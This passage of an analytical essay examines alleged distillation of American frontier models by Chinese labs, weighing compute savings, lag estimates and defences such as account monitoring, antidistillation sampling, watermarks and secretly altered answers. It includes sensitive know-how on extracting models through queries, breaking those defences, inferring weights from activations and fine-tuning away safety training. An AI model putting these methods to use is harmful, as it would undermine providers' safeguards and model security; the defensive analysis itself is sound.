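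However, the total depends heavily on the number of tokens per exchange, which is a guess. MiniMax's alleged traffic was mostly for coding agents, and a program that runs an agent usually resends the whole session so far to the model at every step. Suppose a session has 20 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. The 20 exchanges contain 210,000 tokens, an average of 10,500 each, which is within Lambert's range, but the finished session is only 20,000 tokens long. If all 16.4 million exchanges were like this, they would come from 820,000 sessions and contain about 16 billion tokens of distinct text, slightly less than Olmo 3's data.

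The count may also be too low, because it covers only activity that one provider detected. Lambert notes that outsiders don't know how much these labs used other American models. Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, about nine times the February total for Moonshot and MiniMax combined.

Even an exact count would be a poor measure of the benefit. In the *s1* experiments, 1,000 carefully chosen traces raised a student's score almost as much as the full pool of 59,000. Lambert says most distillation uses many tokens to clean up and refine existing data, leaving a small amount of good training text. A lab that works this way generates a lot of traffic for each example it keeps. Lambert also reports many cases in which text from a particular teacher unexpectedly made the student worse.

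Lambert himself relies on volume when he dismisses DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible. By his own estimate of tokens per exchange, they would contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, not far below the amount used to train the models distilled from R1. His better argument concerns the purpose of the exchanges. Anthropic said they included grading and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, which would add little to a model's general ability.

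### From benchmark scores to saved compute

Epoch AI starts from the fact that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A technique that helps every lab equally leaves that ratio unchanged, so Epoch looks for techniques that help the poorer labs more.

It doubts that better algorithms explain the poorer labs' progress. The richer labs can run more experiments and pay higher salaries, and they produced most of the notable inventions, including reasoning models. Richer and poorer labs can copy each other's published ideas, but a lab that learns of a new method still needs months to train a model with it. Training on a stronger model's answers is the most promising explanation, because it helps whichever lab is behind.

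Epoch's evidence comes from the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's text. It compares each student's pretraining compute with the compute other models need to reach the same score. For example, suppose ordinary models trained with 1, 4 and 16 units of compute score 50, 60 and 70 on a test. If a student whose base model took 1 unit scores 60, distillation has cut the compute needed for that score by a factor of four.

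The saving was several-fold on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and several orders of magnitude on the MATH problems. Epoch considers this difference suspicious. Most of R1's reasoning text was about maths and code, so MATH tests the subject that the training data covered best. A lab that wants a generally capable model should expect a saving closer to the GPQA figure, or lower.

The method also attributes gains to the teacher that a developer could get in other ways. Ordinary models of that period did not write long reasoning traces, but models can learn to do this through reinforcement learning, without a teacher. On MATH, reinforcement learning alone gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen about three-quarters of the improvement that distillation did, though it also takes compute. On AIME, the teacher's text made a much bigger difference.

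Epoch also looks for savings across a broader range of skills. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so distillation reduced the training tokens needed by at most a factor of six. The speed of OpenAI's "mini" models suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

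Votes don't always reveal a loss of ability, as the 2023 imitation models showed. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, GPT-5 has 150.0 points and GPT-5 mini has 145.6. The 4.4-point difference is more than half the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026. OpenAI also had full access to the teacher, unlike a customer. Fewer training tokens and fewer parameters are different savings, and there is no obvious way to convert them into compute.

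Student size also makes these results hard to generalise. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student was nearly as large as its teacher in this respect. Smaller students did progressively worse, and Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. But the models at the centre of the dispute are large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, so results from students with at most 70 billion are a weak guide to what it could gain from Claude.

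DeepSeek's students also had a cooperative teacher and its full reasoning traces, which a customer of a closed reasoning model normally doesn't get. A footnote in Epoch's essay says the students learned from R1's full probabilities too, but by DeepSeek's own account they learned from text alone, so the result didn't depend on access to probabilities. The students still benefited from the full traces, which probably makes Epoch's figure too high for a lab copying a closed model.

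The method also misses one saving. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute, since a developer with money but too few chips can pay a provider to generate its training data. Olmo 3's developers used millions of donated GPU-hours for synthetic data, which they could not have afforded. Buying answers is also less risky than buying a cluster, because the developer pays only for what it uses. A Chinese lab with limited access to chips would gain more from this shortcut than an American one.

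Epoch presents its estimate of a "several-fold" saving as a weak guess. That looks more like an upper limit than a typical value for a model with broad abilities, but the saving could be far larger for a narrow skill with good traces.

### What reinforcement learning leaves to the student

Reinforcement learning trains the student on its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute at this stage, according to Interconnects, and another model can't generate them for the student. The more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, the less of it a rival can copy through distillation.

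A teacher can still grade the attempts, as Claude allegedly did for DeepSeek, but Lambert doubts that this helps much because grading by a model is unreliable and using the strongest models would cost too much. He also points out that the number of exchanges reported for DeepSeek was tiny. DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning on a Qwen model ran for more than 10,000 steps. If each step needed 500 grades, the run would need 5 million, or 33 times the 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February report. The 12.1 million that Anthropic reported for July would be enough, although the count doesn't show how many were grades.

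Lambert expects distillation to be most useful when a model moves into a field where it is weak. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A developer could collect physics problems, get a frontier model to solve them, and fine-tune its own model on the solutions before starting reinforcement learning. Prompts are often the hardest part to obtain. A typical set has around a million prompts, and many need a specially built environment if the developer wants to use them in reinforcement learning later.

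Such a start can matter more than its size suggests. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 tries, and the developer lets it make 16 attempts at each problem. The chance of at least one success is 1.6%, so on about 98 problems out of 100 the model earns no reward and learns nothing. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises the success rate to one in 20, the chance of at least one success becomes 56%, which gives reinforcement learning enough successes to reward. Reinforcement learning may then account for nearly all of the final score, even though it would have made little or no progress without the copied solutions.

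Lambert judges the importance of distillation by its share of the total improvement, which he says is shrinking. That share would understate its value in a case like this one, where distillation gives a model its start on a skill. Models had little need for such a start in maths, since reinforcement learning without a teacher took R1-Zero close to R1's final AIME score. So Lambert's view fits maths well, and the official's view is most plausible for skills that a Chinese model could barely attempt.

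A developer may not need a closed model to get started, either. Lambert reports that the builders of open training sets have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best, as in the OpenThoughts experiments. If an open-weight teacher would have worked as well, the copier gained little by using Claude, however many exchanges it collected.

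Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that distillation from closed American models contributed little, if anything, to Kimi K3. His argument rests partly on how good K3 is, which is weak evidence, since successful distillation would also produce a good model. The timing is better evidence, because Fable 5 probably came out too late to be used in training either K3 or Z.AI's GLM-5.2, though older Claude models came out early enough.

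Moonshot attributes part of its progress to its own engineering, reporting that changes to K3's architecture, together with better training and data, made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2. The figure comes from the company's launch post, and the better data could include distilled data. Still, this gain from one generation of a single lab's models is comparable to what Epoch credits to distillation, which supports the view that distillation is one factor among several.

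### Labs that lack data

Xu divides the Chinese labs into independents (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) and those owned by larger companies (Alibaba's Qwen, Xiaomi's MiMo and ByteDance's Seed). The company-owned labs can use data from their parents' other businesses, much as Google can train Gemini on YouTube. Independent labs have no such source, and Xu found no developed Chinese industry that could supply them. American labs pay specialist vendors millions of dollars to have software engineers and consultants write and check training examples. One Chinese team told him it had tried local vendors and given up because the quality was poor.

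This explains the February accusations well, since all three accused labs were independent. It fits the later ones less well, because Anthropic has since attributed the largest campaign by far to Alibaba and a small one to Xiaomi. Xu had allowed that big companies might also distil, but thought they needed it much less. That may still be right, since a large volume of queries doesn't prove a large need. But it is hard to see why Alibaba would generate 151 million exchanges if its own businesses already supplied what Qwen lacked. Shopping records and customer-service chats are probably a poor substitute for worked examples of an agent writing code.

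Xu expects cutting off distillation to be a temporary setback. Labelling data is a low-margin business that is easy to enter, so he thinks Chinese vendors would appear if demand were strong enough. By July Lambert was already hearing more about an emerging data industry in China, though with budgets far below Anthropic's. If Xu is right, distillation has sped up some labs without giving them abilities they couldn't have developed otherwise, and blocking it would give American companies limited extra time.

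### Measures of the lag

Most claims about Chinese progress refer to a lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level and a rival matching it. Estimates in 2026 range from about two to ten months, partly because analysts measure different things.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. Epoch AI does this with its own index for every day from January to May 2026. It finds an average lag of four months, counting an open model as level with a closed one if the closed model is not significantly better. The average would be six months if the open model had to score higher outright. Epoch AI also separately measures how far Chinese models trailed American ones from 2023 to 2025.

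*How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro for the US government. Two other estimates cover only cyberattack skills: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

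| Source | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese models | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public questions | Best open-weight models | 4 to 6 months |
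| *How far behind are open models?*, private questions | Best open-weight models | 8 to 10 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models, by task length | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026, cyber skills | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026, cyber skills | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

In the table, open-weight models look almost twice as far behind on private questions, which their developers can't have seen, as on public ones. This suggests that some developers trained on the public tests or tuned their models to them. The private gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because outside companies often host the open models for these tests and can introduce subtle faults. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

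None of these figures shows why a lag exists or changes. A lag measured in months depends on the leader's speed as well as the follower's. If a rival is 8 points behind and the frontier rises by 12 points a year, the rival is eight months behind. If the frontier speeds up to 24 points a year and the rival keeps pace, the gap is still 8 points, but the lag falls to four months.

A steady lag also doesn't show whether a rival used distillation. A lab that copied each new Claude model would always trail by the time it took to collect answers and train on them, but a lab that copied only the ideas behind a model would also trail by a few months while it worked out the method and ran its own training.

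Companies that nobody in this dispute has accused of distillation have lagged by similar amounts. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its July 2024 release, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at its release. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

The timing of the catch-up also fits poorly with the official's claim. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by SCSP, an American think tank that wants stronger protection for American models, charts the best American and Chinese scores on Epoch's index. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. The US agencies date the distillation campaigns to "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before the earliest campaigns they describe, and the gap grew during their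 first year.

This evidence isn't conclusive. SCSP's values are approximate, earlier campaigns may have gone undetected, and Chinese labs could have learned from ChatGPT text on the web well before 2024. Without distillation, the gap might have widened further in 2025. In SCSP's later comparison, K3 scored 158 and Fable 5 scored 163, so the gap narrowed again in 2026, when the reported distillation volumes were much larger. SCSP says benchmark scores can't separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

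### Evidence that could settle it

The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without answers collected from a closed model, and compare the two versions after all reinforcement learning is finished. Comparing them earlier could overstate the effect of distillation, because later training may close the gap. The Chinese labs could run this test on their own models but have little reason to publish the results.

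Outsiders could run a smaller version with an open-weight base model and three groups. One would go straight to reinforcement learning, one would first learn from an open-weight teacher, and one would first learn from a closed model's visible answers, with the provider's permission. If the official is right, the third group should finish well ahead on most skills. If Lambert is right, it should have a clear lead only in new fields, and perhaps none over the group with the open-weight teacher. Repeating the test with several sizes of base model would also properly measure Epoch's compute saving by showing how much larger an undistilled model has to be to match a distilled one.

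Models that outsiders can't query offer different evidence. Anthropic did not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, and when AISI tested it in April, it saw one of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has recorded. AISI cautions against using its figure of four to seven months to predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. If open-weight models take much longer than usual to match skills that only a restricted model has, access to answers was probably helping them before, but if they take about as long as usual, distillation was probably not what kept them close. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.5, which was on sale, showed a similar jump the same month, and because a restricted model may be ahead for reasons that also make it harder to match, such as the compute behind it.

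Xu predicts that an effective cutoff would slow independent labs for a while but barely affect labs inside large companies. Providers could test this by comparing the dates when they closed the accounts they attribute to each company with how far that company's later models lagged. The test would work only if several providers acted together, since a lab that loses access to Claude can turn to GPT or Gemini.

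## Attempts to make outputs harder to copy

Providers already try to prevent copying, although there is limited evidence about how much it helps their rivals. They can stop suspicious accounts from collecting answers, show customers less of a model's reasoning, or change the answers so that they make worse training data. They can also put a hidden mark in the text and look for it later in other companies' models. Nearly all of these measures also have drawbacks for honest customers, because they get the same answers as copiers.

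### Watching the accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic said it had built classifiers to detect signs of distillation in its traffic, and tools to recognise groups of accounts acting together. It also said it had tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and was sharing technical signs of copying with other labs and cloud companies. The September joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI adds other warning signs, including heavy use relative to the price of a subscription and new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage.

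OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, reported that the company had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which it traced to the first week of July. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* gave early evidence that new methods had reduced the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%.

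Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July. Over a similar period, a 90% cut would leave about 15 million, and a 99% cut would leave 1.5 million, still ten times what Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Anthropic can count only the traffic it recognises, so these figures exclude any copier it has missed. A student model's ability also falls much more slowly than the amount of its training data, as the *s1* experiments showed.

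The agencies also want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records, because each sees only part of a campaign. SecureWorld points out that competing labs have no established way to do this and that the advisory doesn't say who would organise it.

### Showing less of the reasoning

OpenAI has shown summaries instead of raw reasoning traces since o1, partly to stop rivals from training on them. Anthropic does the same for Claude 4, according to Libon and colleagues. They also describe two measures revealed when the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, leaked in March 2026. One summarised the reasoning the model writes between tool uses. The other silently added descriptions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions. A student model trained on recordings of such sessions would presumably learn to call the fake tools.

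Outside researchers probably lose the most from summaries, because they see only these, while OpenAI can still monitor its models' unaltered reasoning.

A provider can't hide much more than this, because the final answer has to be useful. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematical proof. Leaving out steps would hinder the researcher who asked for the proof as much as it would hinder a copier.

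### Antidistillation sampling

A group at Carnegie Mellon University looked for a way to keep showing traces without giving away good training data. The method of Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, changes which tokens the teacher picks. The aim is a trace that still solves the problem but makes a student worse if it trains on it. The provider doesn't know which student a copier will use, so it works with a stand-in, a small open-weight model:

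1. The provider chooses a skill to protect, such as school maths, and measures the stand-in's loss on it. It then calculates which small change to the stand-in's weights would raise that loss fastest.
2. It saves a second copy of the stand-in with that change made, so this copy is slightly worse at maths.
3. Each time the teacher is about to write a token, both copies read the text so far and give every possible next token a probability.
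4. A token gets a bonus if the worse copy finds it more likely than the original stand-in does, and a penalty if it finds it less likely.
5. The teacher draws its token from its own probabilities, adjusted by the bonuses and penalties.

Step 4 works because training on a token changes a student's weights in whatever direction makes that token more likely. If the harmful change from step 2 also makes the token more likely, training on it moves the student partly in the harmful direction.

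Write *q*(k) for the teacher's probability for token k, *p*(k) for the stand-in's and *p′*(k) for the worse copy's. The teacher then samples each token in proportion to

exp( log q(k) / τ + λ · (log p′(k) − log p(k)) / ε )

where τ is the temperature, ε is the size of the change in step 2 and λ sets the strength of the defence. With λ at zero, the teacher writes as usual.

Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6, "therefore" 0.3 and "anyway" 0.1. If the second term is −0.5 for "so", 0 for "therefore" and +0.5 for "anyway", the three weights become 0.36, 0.30 and 0.16. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20. "So" is still the most likely word, but "anyway" is now twice as likely as before. Slight shifts like this at every position add up over a trace of several thousand tokens.

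Savani and colleagues' method finds harmful tokens with only two runs of the small model per generated token. Trying a training step on each token in the vocabulary and measuring the damage would be far too slow.

The teacher was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's text. The stand-in was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen and the student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama, so the harm carried over to a student from another family. The teacher could still answer 70% of questions correctly, while the student performed worse than if it had never trained on the teacher's text. Raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's choices more random, did the same damage to the student only when the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%.

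### What the trade-off means

Libon and colleagues put the trade-off at about a 40% loss of accuracy for the student against a 20% loss for the teacher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The teacher's loss is in percentage points, from roughly 90% to 70%. They don't say whether the student's is too, but giving the two figures side by side suggests it is. If so, a student that started at 60% would fall to 20%, whereas losing 40% of its score would leave it at 36%.

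If the teacher's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, honest customers get three wrong answers in ten instead of one. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% relative loss, from 90% to 81%, would probably be too much for a provider to accept.

Savani and colleagues also published sample traces that show how the teacher's reasoning degraded. At a setting where the teacher scored 82%, its reasoning on a problem about saving up for a wallet was close to normal, with odd slips such as "1000 minus 95" and a final line about "Stingy Betty". At 71%, its trace for a question about a painter's sales was mostly the word "fiber", followed by a statement that it was "not designed to help with painting charges or sales calculations" and then the correct total of $1,200.

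Judged by accuracy alone, that would count as a success. But the method was meant to let providers keep showing their models' reasoning, and nobody could use this trace to check the model's work. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, call this "anti-distillation hacking" and argue that tests of a defence should measure whether the traces are readable as well as whether the answers are right. They also found traces that switched language halfway through answering an English question, and they object that running the stand-in for every token slows the service down.

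### Training the defence in, or rewriting afterwards

Dao and colleagues do the work in an earlier training stage instead of while the model is answering. They leave the teacher's weights unchanged and attach a small network, called an adapter, that adjusts the teacher's scores just before the teacher picks a token. During training, a stand-in student is again used to find where imitation is easy to disrupt. The adapter learns to shift probability at those points, but only among tokens that were already fairly likely.

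The adapter is trained to stay close to the original teacher while making the text harder to learn from. These goals can conflict, and with a fixed balance between them, the first can undo the second. The training procedure therefore measures how much the goals agree at each step, giving the protective goal more weight when they conflict and less when they agree.

Once the adapter is trained, the provider no longer needs the stand-in. The provider can set the defence's strength anywhere from 0, which restores the original teacher exactly, to 1. Dao and colleagues report that students learned much less from the protected teacher, while the teacher's accuracy and fluency changed little.

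Another approach edits a model's traces after they are written, without changing the model itself. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that training on rewritten traces lowered students' scores to about 10% on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test with ten options per question. That is what guessing would give, so the students had probably lost abilities they had before training on the traces. Replacing just 30 tokens in each trace had little effect, so the edits have to be fairly extensive.

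*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) instead changes only the parts of a trace that influence a student most, and its design accounts for the chance that someone will notice. This makes sense because altered text is useful only while the copier trusts it. It is also a little worrying, because an honest reader who isn't looking for alterations is even less likely to find them than a copier who is.

### Giving many accounts the same answers

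The methods described so far all change what the teacher is likely to write, but the method in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, May 2026) changes only the random numbers used to generate an answer.

The prompt and the random numbers used to pick tokens together determine a model's reply. Providers normally draw fresh numbers for every request. Diao and colleagues' software computes them from a secret key, the meaning of the prompt and the number of times the account has already asked something similar. A customer with one account can't tell the difference, because each answer is exactly as likely as it would be with fresh numbers and repeated questions still get independent answers. But when two accounts ask similar questions for the first time, the software uses the same random numbers for both, so their answers tend to match.

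In the simplest version, which uses no prompts, the defence gives every account the same answers. A copier that makes 100 requests from each of 50 accounts collects 5,000 answers, but only 100 different ones. Statistical learning theory puts an upper limit on the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data. This limit normally shrinks with the square root of the total number of answers, but under the defence it shrinks only with the square root of the number per account. The copier's limit is therefore about 1/√100, or 0.1, the same as with a single account. Without the defence it would be about 1/√5,000, or 0.014, which is one-seventh as large. With real prompts, the size of the increase also depends on how wide a range of questions the task covers.

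Diao and colleagues tested the idea on maths and code, using a large Qwen teacher and three smaller students, and on pictures, with the requests divided among 50 accounts. The students got worse in both cases, while the answers a single user sees kept their quality.

However, the method is "lossless" only for one customer at a time. Two pupils who give a chatbot the same essay question from separate accounts could hand in much the same essay, and a company whose staff each have an account would get less variety than it pays for. The method also reduces the number of different answers a copier gets, but not their quality, so it may not help the provider much when a student model can learn a skill from a thousand good traces.

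### Stating who the copier is

A figure such as "40% for 20%" is a result against one particular copier. Libon and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, argued in June 2026 that nobody can compare defences, or say whether one works, without stating what the copier is able to do. They describe a copier by three things:

- The query budget is the total number of calls to the teacher.
- The data budget is the number of different prompts the copier has.
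- The interface profile covers what a customer can send besides the prompt, what the provider does to an answer before returning it, and what comes back with the text, such as log-probabilities.

Most earlier work combined the budgets for prompts and calls into one number. Libon and colleagues separate them because good prompts are often harder to get than calls. A copier might afford a million calls but have only 50,000 questions worth asking. They don't count anything the copier does on its own computers toward either budget, since the provider has no control over it.

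They then used antidistillation sampling as a test case, keeping Savani and colleagues' models, questions and training set-up and looking at settings where the teacher still scored at least 70%. Savani and colleagues had assumed a very simple copier, and most of the reported protection disappeared against one with somewhat more resources. Even with the original budget, the protection was weaker than reported. Changing a single feature of the interface also changed the conclusion about the defence, so a provider would have to retest it whenever it changed its API.

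They tested only this one defence and don't claim to have found the best attack. But they note that the other published defences of this kind were tested against similarly simple copiers, so the numbers for rewritten traces deserve the same caution. Javaheri and colleagues add that protection measured right after distillation may not survive the further training a serious developer would do.

Researchers in other areas of security published defences against manipulated images, and filters meant to stop AI models from learning artists' styles, but later work broke them with attacks that adapted to the defence. Libon and colleagues worry most about false confidence. A company or regulator that believes the outputs are protected has less reason to look for a better defence.

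### Marks that survive in a student

A provider that can't prevent copying may still be able to prove that it happened. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's text that readers don't notice but that someone with a secret key can test for. In a common design, the software uses the key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each new token, then makes tokens from one half slightly more likely. The division changes at each position, so no word is favoured everywhere.

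Ordinary text contains about 50% favoured tokens, because its writer didn't know the key, while watermarked text contains more. A student model trained on watermarked text learns which words tend to follow which, including the bias toward favoured tokens. Its own output then contains slightly more favoured tokens than chance would produce, although nobody is watermarking it.

A small excess is enough if the sample is long. Suppose the provider collects 10,000 tokens from the suspected student and finds that 5,200 are favoured. Chance would give 5,000, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. The count is four standard deviations too high, which would happen by luck about once in 30,000 tests. In a 500-token sample, the same 52% would be 260 tokens against an expected 250, with a standard deviation of 11, and would prove nothing. (This treats the tokens as independent, which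 is only roughly true, so a real test has to be more careful.)

Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a watermark can be detected in students fine-tuned on marked text, and called such watermarks "radioactive". According to Diao and colleagues' summary, the trace was detectable even when only a small fraction of the training data was marked. Other researchers have designed marks specifically to be detectable in students. GINSEW hides a secret wave-shaped signal in the teacher's sampling. Antidistillation fingerprinting, published in 2026, adds a fingerprint term to the way the teacher generates text.

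A watermark found in a released model would show that its training data included marked text. This evidence would fill a gap in the 2026 accusations, since account records don't show which model was trained on the answers.

Finding a provider's watermark in another model would not show how the watermarked text got into its training data. A model trained on web pages that contain the provider's answers, as DeepSeek says its base model was, could carry a faint mark even if its developer never opened an account. A strong mark, concentrated in skills that match a known distillation campaign, would be harder to explain by web data alone. Outsiders could check a claim of copying only if the provider shared its key or a neutral body ran the test. Most watermarks also change the teacher's probabilities a little, which slightly distorts the outputs honest customers receive, and they provide evidence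 only after the copying is done.

### Altering answers in secret

Some researchers have proposed changing answers only for customers who look suspicious. Diao and colleagues describe one such system, QUEEN, which tracks how sensitive a customer's queries are and starts distorting the scores it returns once that sensitivity passes a threshold. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended that providers across the industry "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to reduce the benefit of copying.

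SecureWorld lists the proposed changes as shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, and variations in style. Providers would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the changes, but not the account holder, because a distiller who knew could adapt to them.

Giving a different correct solution or shallower reasoning is a milder change than the nonsense in the worst antidistillation traces. A different correct solution has almost no effect on an honest customer, while shallower reasoning gives them a worse product at the same price. But mild changes probably also protect less. In Savani and colleagues' experiments, the student ended up worse than it started only at settings that also made the teacher much less accurate.

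The number of honest customers affected depends on how sure a provider must be before it alters answers. The advisory's summary refers to suspected attempts, whereas Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, describes the targets as "high-confidence" malicious requests. Suppose a provider has a million heavy users, of whom 1,000 are copiers. A detector that catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 900 copiers and 9,990 honest customers, so more than nine in ten of the people getting altered answers would be honest. If it wrongly flagged only one honest customer in 10,000, about 100 honest customers would get altered answers, or one in ten of those flagged.

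The Next Web objects that anyone flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to find out. This makes the mistake harder to correct than a wrongful ban, because a company whose account is closed will complain the same day, while one that gets slightly worse code may unknowingly put it into its product.

The exemption for researchers helps only those the provider knows about. A university group that sends thousands of benchmark questions from an ordinary account looks a lot like someone copying the model. If the provider altered its answers, the group would publish scores that were too low, and other people would rely on them.

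The agencies published the recommendation, so customers know about it too. As SecureWorld notes, legitimate heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting the full product. A business that notices a drop in quality can't easily tell whether its own prompts have got worse, the provider has updated the model, or the provider has flagged the business as a possible distiller.

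## What text access already gives away, compared with deeper access

Several proposals would give outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, deeper access to a model than customers get. Developers worry that someone will use that access to copy the model. But any customer can already train a student model on the model's answers, so only part of the copying risk, called the marginal risk, comes from the deeper access.

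### Marginal risk

For any kind of access,

marginal risk = risk with that access − risk with text-only access

Risk here means the expected harm from copying, which depends on how likely someone is to make a copy and how much of the model the copy captures.

Estimates of the danger of deeper access are too high if they don't subtract what text access already gives away. In the maths experiment by Nie and colleagues, a student recovered 96% of the teacher's added skill from written solutions alone, 56% from the teacher's full scores alone, and 103% from both, slightly beating the teacher. Treating the 56% as the added danger of releasing the scores would ignore how much the solutions already gave away. Adding the scores to the solutions raised test accuracy from 43.0% to 45.7%, and each figure varied by about one point between training runs. On programming problems, text alone brought the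 student to the teacher's level, leaving no gap for the scores to close.

In these tests, the student and teacher started from the same base model, which makes copying easier than usual. Scores might help more when the copier starts from a different base model.

Text access gives away less than the weights do. Even with R1's complete traces, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student stayed about nine points behind R1 on the graduate science questions, while anyone who downloaded R1 got all of its ability. Treating text access as a full leak is therefore the opposite mistake. It makes the two terms equal, so the marginal risk of any deeper access is zero, even if the provider hands over the weights.

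The baseline also changes over time. When a provider hides its reasoning traces or closes copiers' accounts, the risk from text access falls. The marginal risk of evaluation programmes that still show raw traces then rises, because evaluators have a bigger advantage over customers even though the evaluators' own access is the same.

### What each kind of access gives a copier

| Access | What the copier obtains | How exact the copy is | What the copier must supply | What the provider can still do |
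|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Written answers to the copier's prompts | Approximate, and best on skills the prompts cover | Base model, prompts, computing power, days to months of collecting | Limit, alter or cut off further answers |
| Log-probabilities | The same, plus scores for the likeliest tokens | Slightly closer; the final layer exactly, up to a transformation, where the interface allows it | The same, with fewer queries | Withdraw the scores |
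| Fine-tuning | Answers from a private version of the model, which may refuse less | Approximate, as with text | The same, plus examples for the fine-tuning | Screen the examples, delete the private version |
| Activations | Numbers that pass between the model's layers | Possibly close to the original weights | Knowledge of the architecture and a huge number of readings | Cap the readings or return only results computed from them |
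| Weights | The whole model | Exact | Hardware to run it | Nothing, once someone has copied them |

If a copier has only text access, the provider can stop the copying partway, and the copier has to collect answers again for each new model. But the provider can't take back the answers already saved or the student model trained on them.

Charnock and colleagues stress the security risk that log-probabilities can reveal details such as a model's width. Those details are of little value to someone copying the model. Full scores on text that the student model wrote would be much more useful, because they would allow the token-by-token grading that developers use to distil their own models. A provider could reduce the risk by giving evaluators full scores on an agreed set of test questions, but not on whatever text they submit.

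Fine-tuning leaves the weights on the provider's servers, so the customer can still take away only text. It adds to the copying risk mainly when it changes which questions the model will answer. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. A copier could then collect answers that the public model would refuse to give. For maths or ordinary programming, where the public model doesn't refuse, fine-tuning access adds much less risk.

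Activations are different because they can expose the weights themselves. Much of a language model's computation is multiplying a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W to get another list, y. Someone who can read both x and y gets linear equations for W, just as researchers got equations for a logistic regression's weights from its replies in 2016. A matrix with 4,096 columns would take 4,096 independent readings, which several thousand tokens of text might supply. The non-linear steps that prevent extraction from outside are no longer an obstacle, because the copier can see the numbers going into and coming out of each one.

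Bucknall and Trager (2023) say in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* that someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximately infer the weights "without significant difficulty". This depends heavily on how comprehensive the access is. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, and the copier needs at least that many output numbers to solve for them. Copying a trillion parameters this way would require extracting about a trillion numbers from the provider's system, or two terabytes at two bytes each. An evaluator who reads one layer of width 4,096 over a million tokens takes about 4 billion numbers, less than half a percent of that. So a provider can allow a good deal of research on activations and still notice an attempt to reconstruct the model.

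A leak of weights is immediate and permanent. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and someone posted the full weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites this leak as an example of accidental exposure. It gave away a strong pretrained model, which copiers of ChatGPT could not get from its answers.

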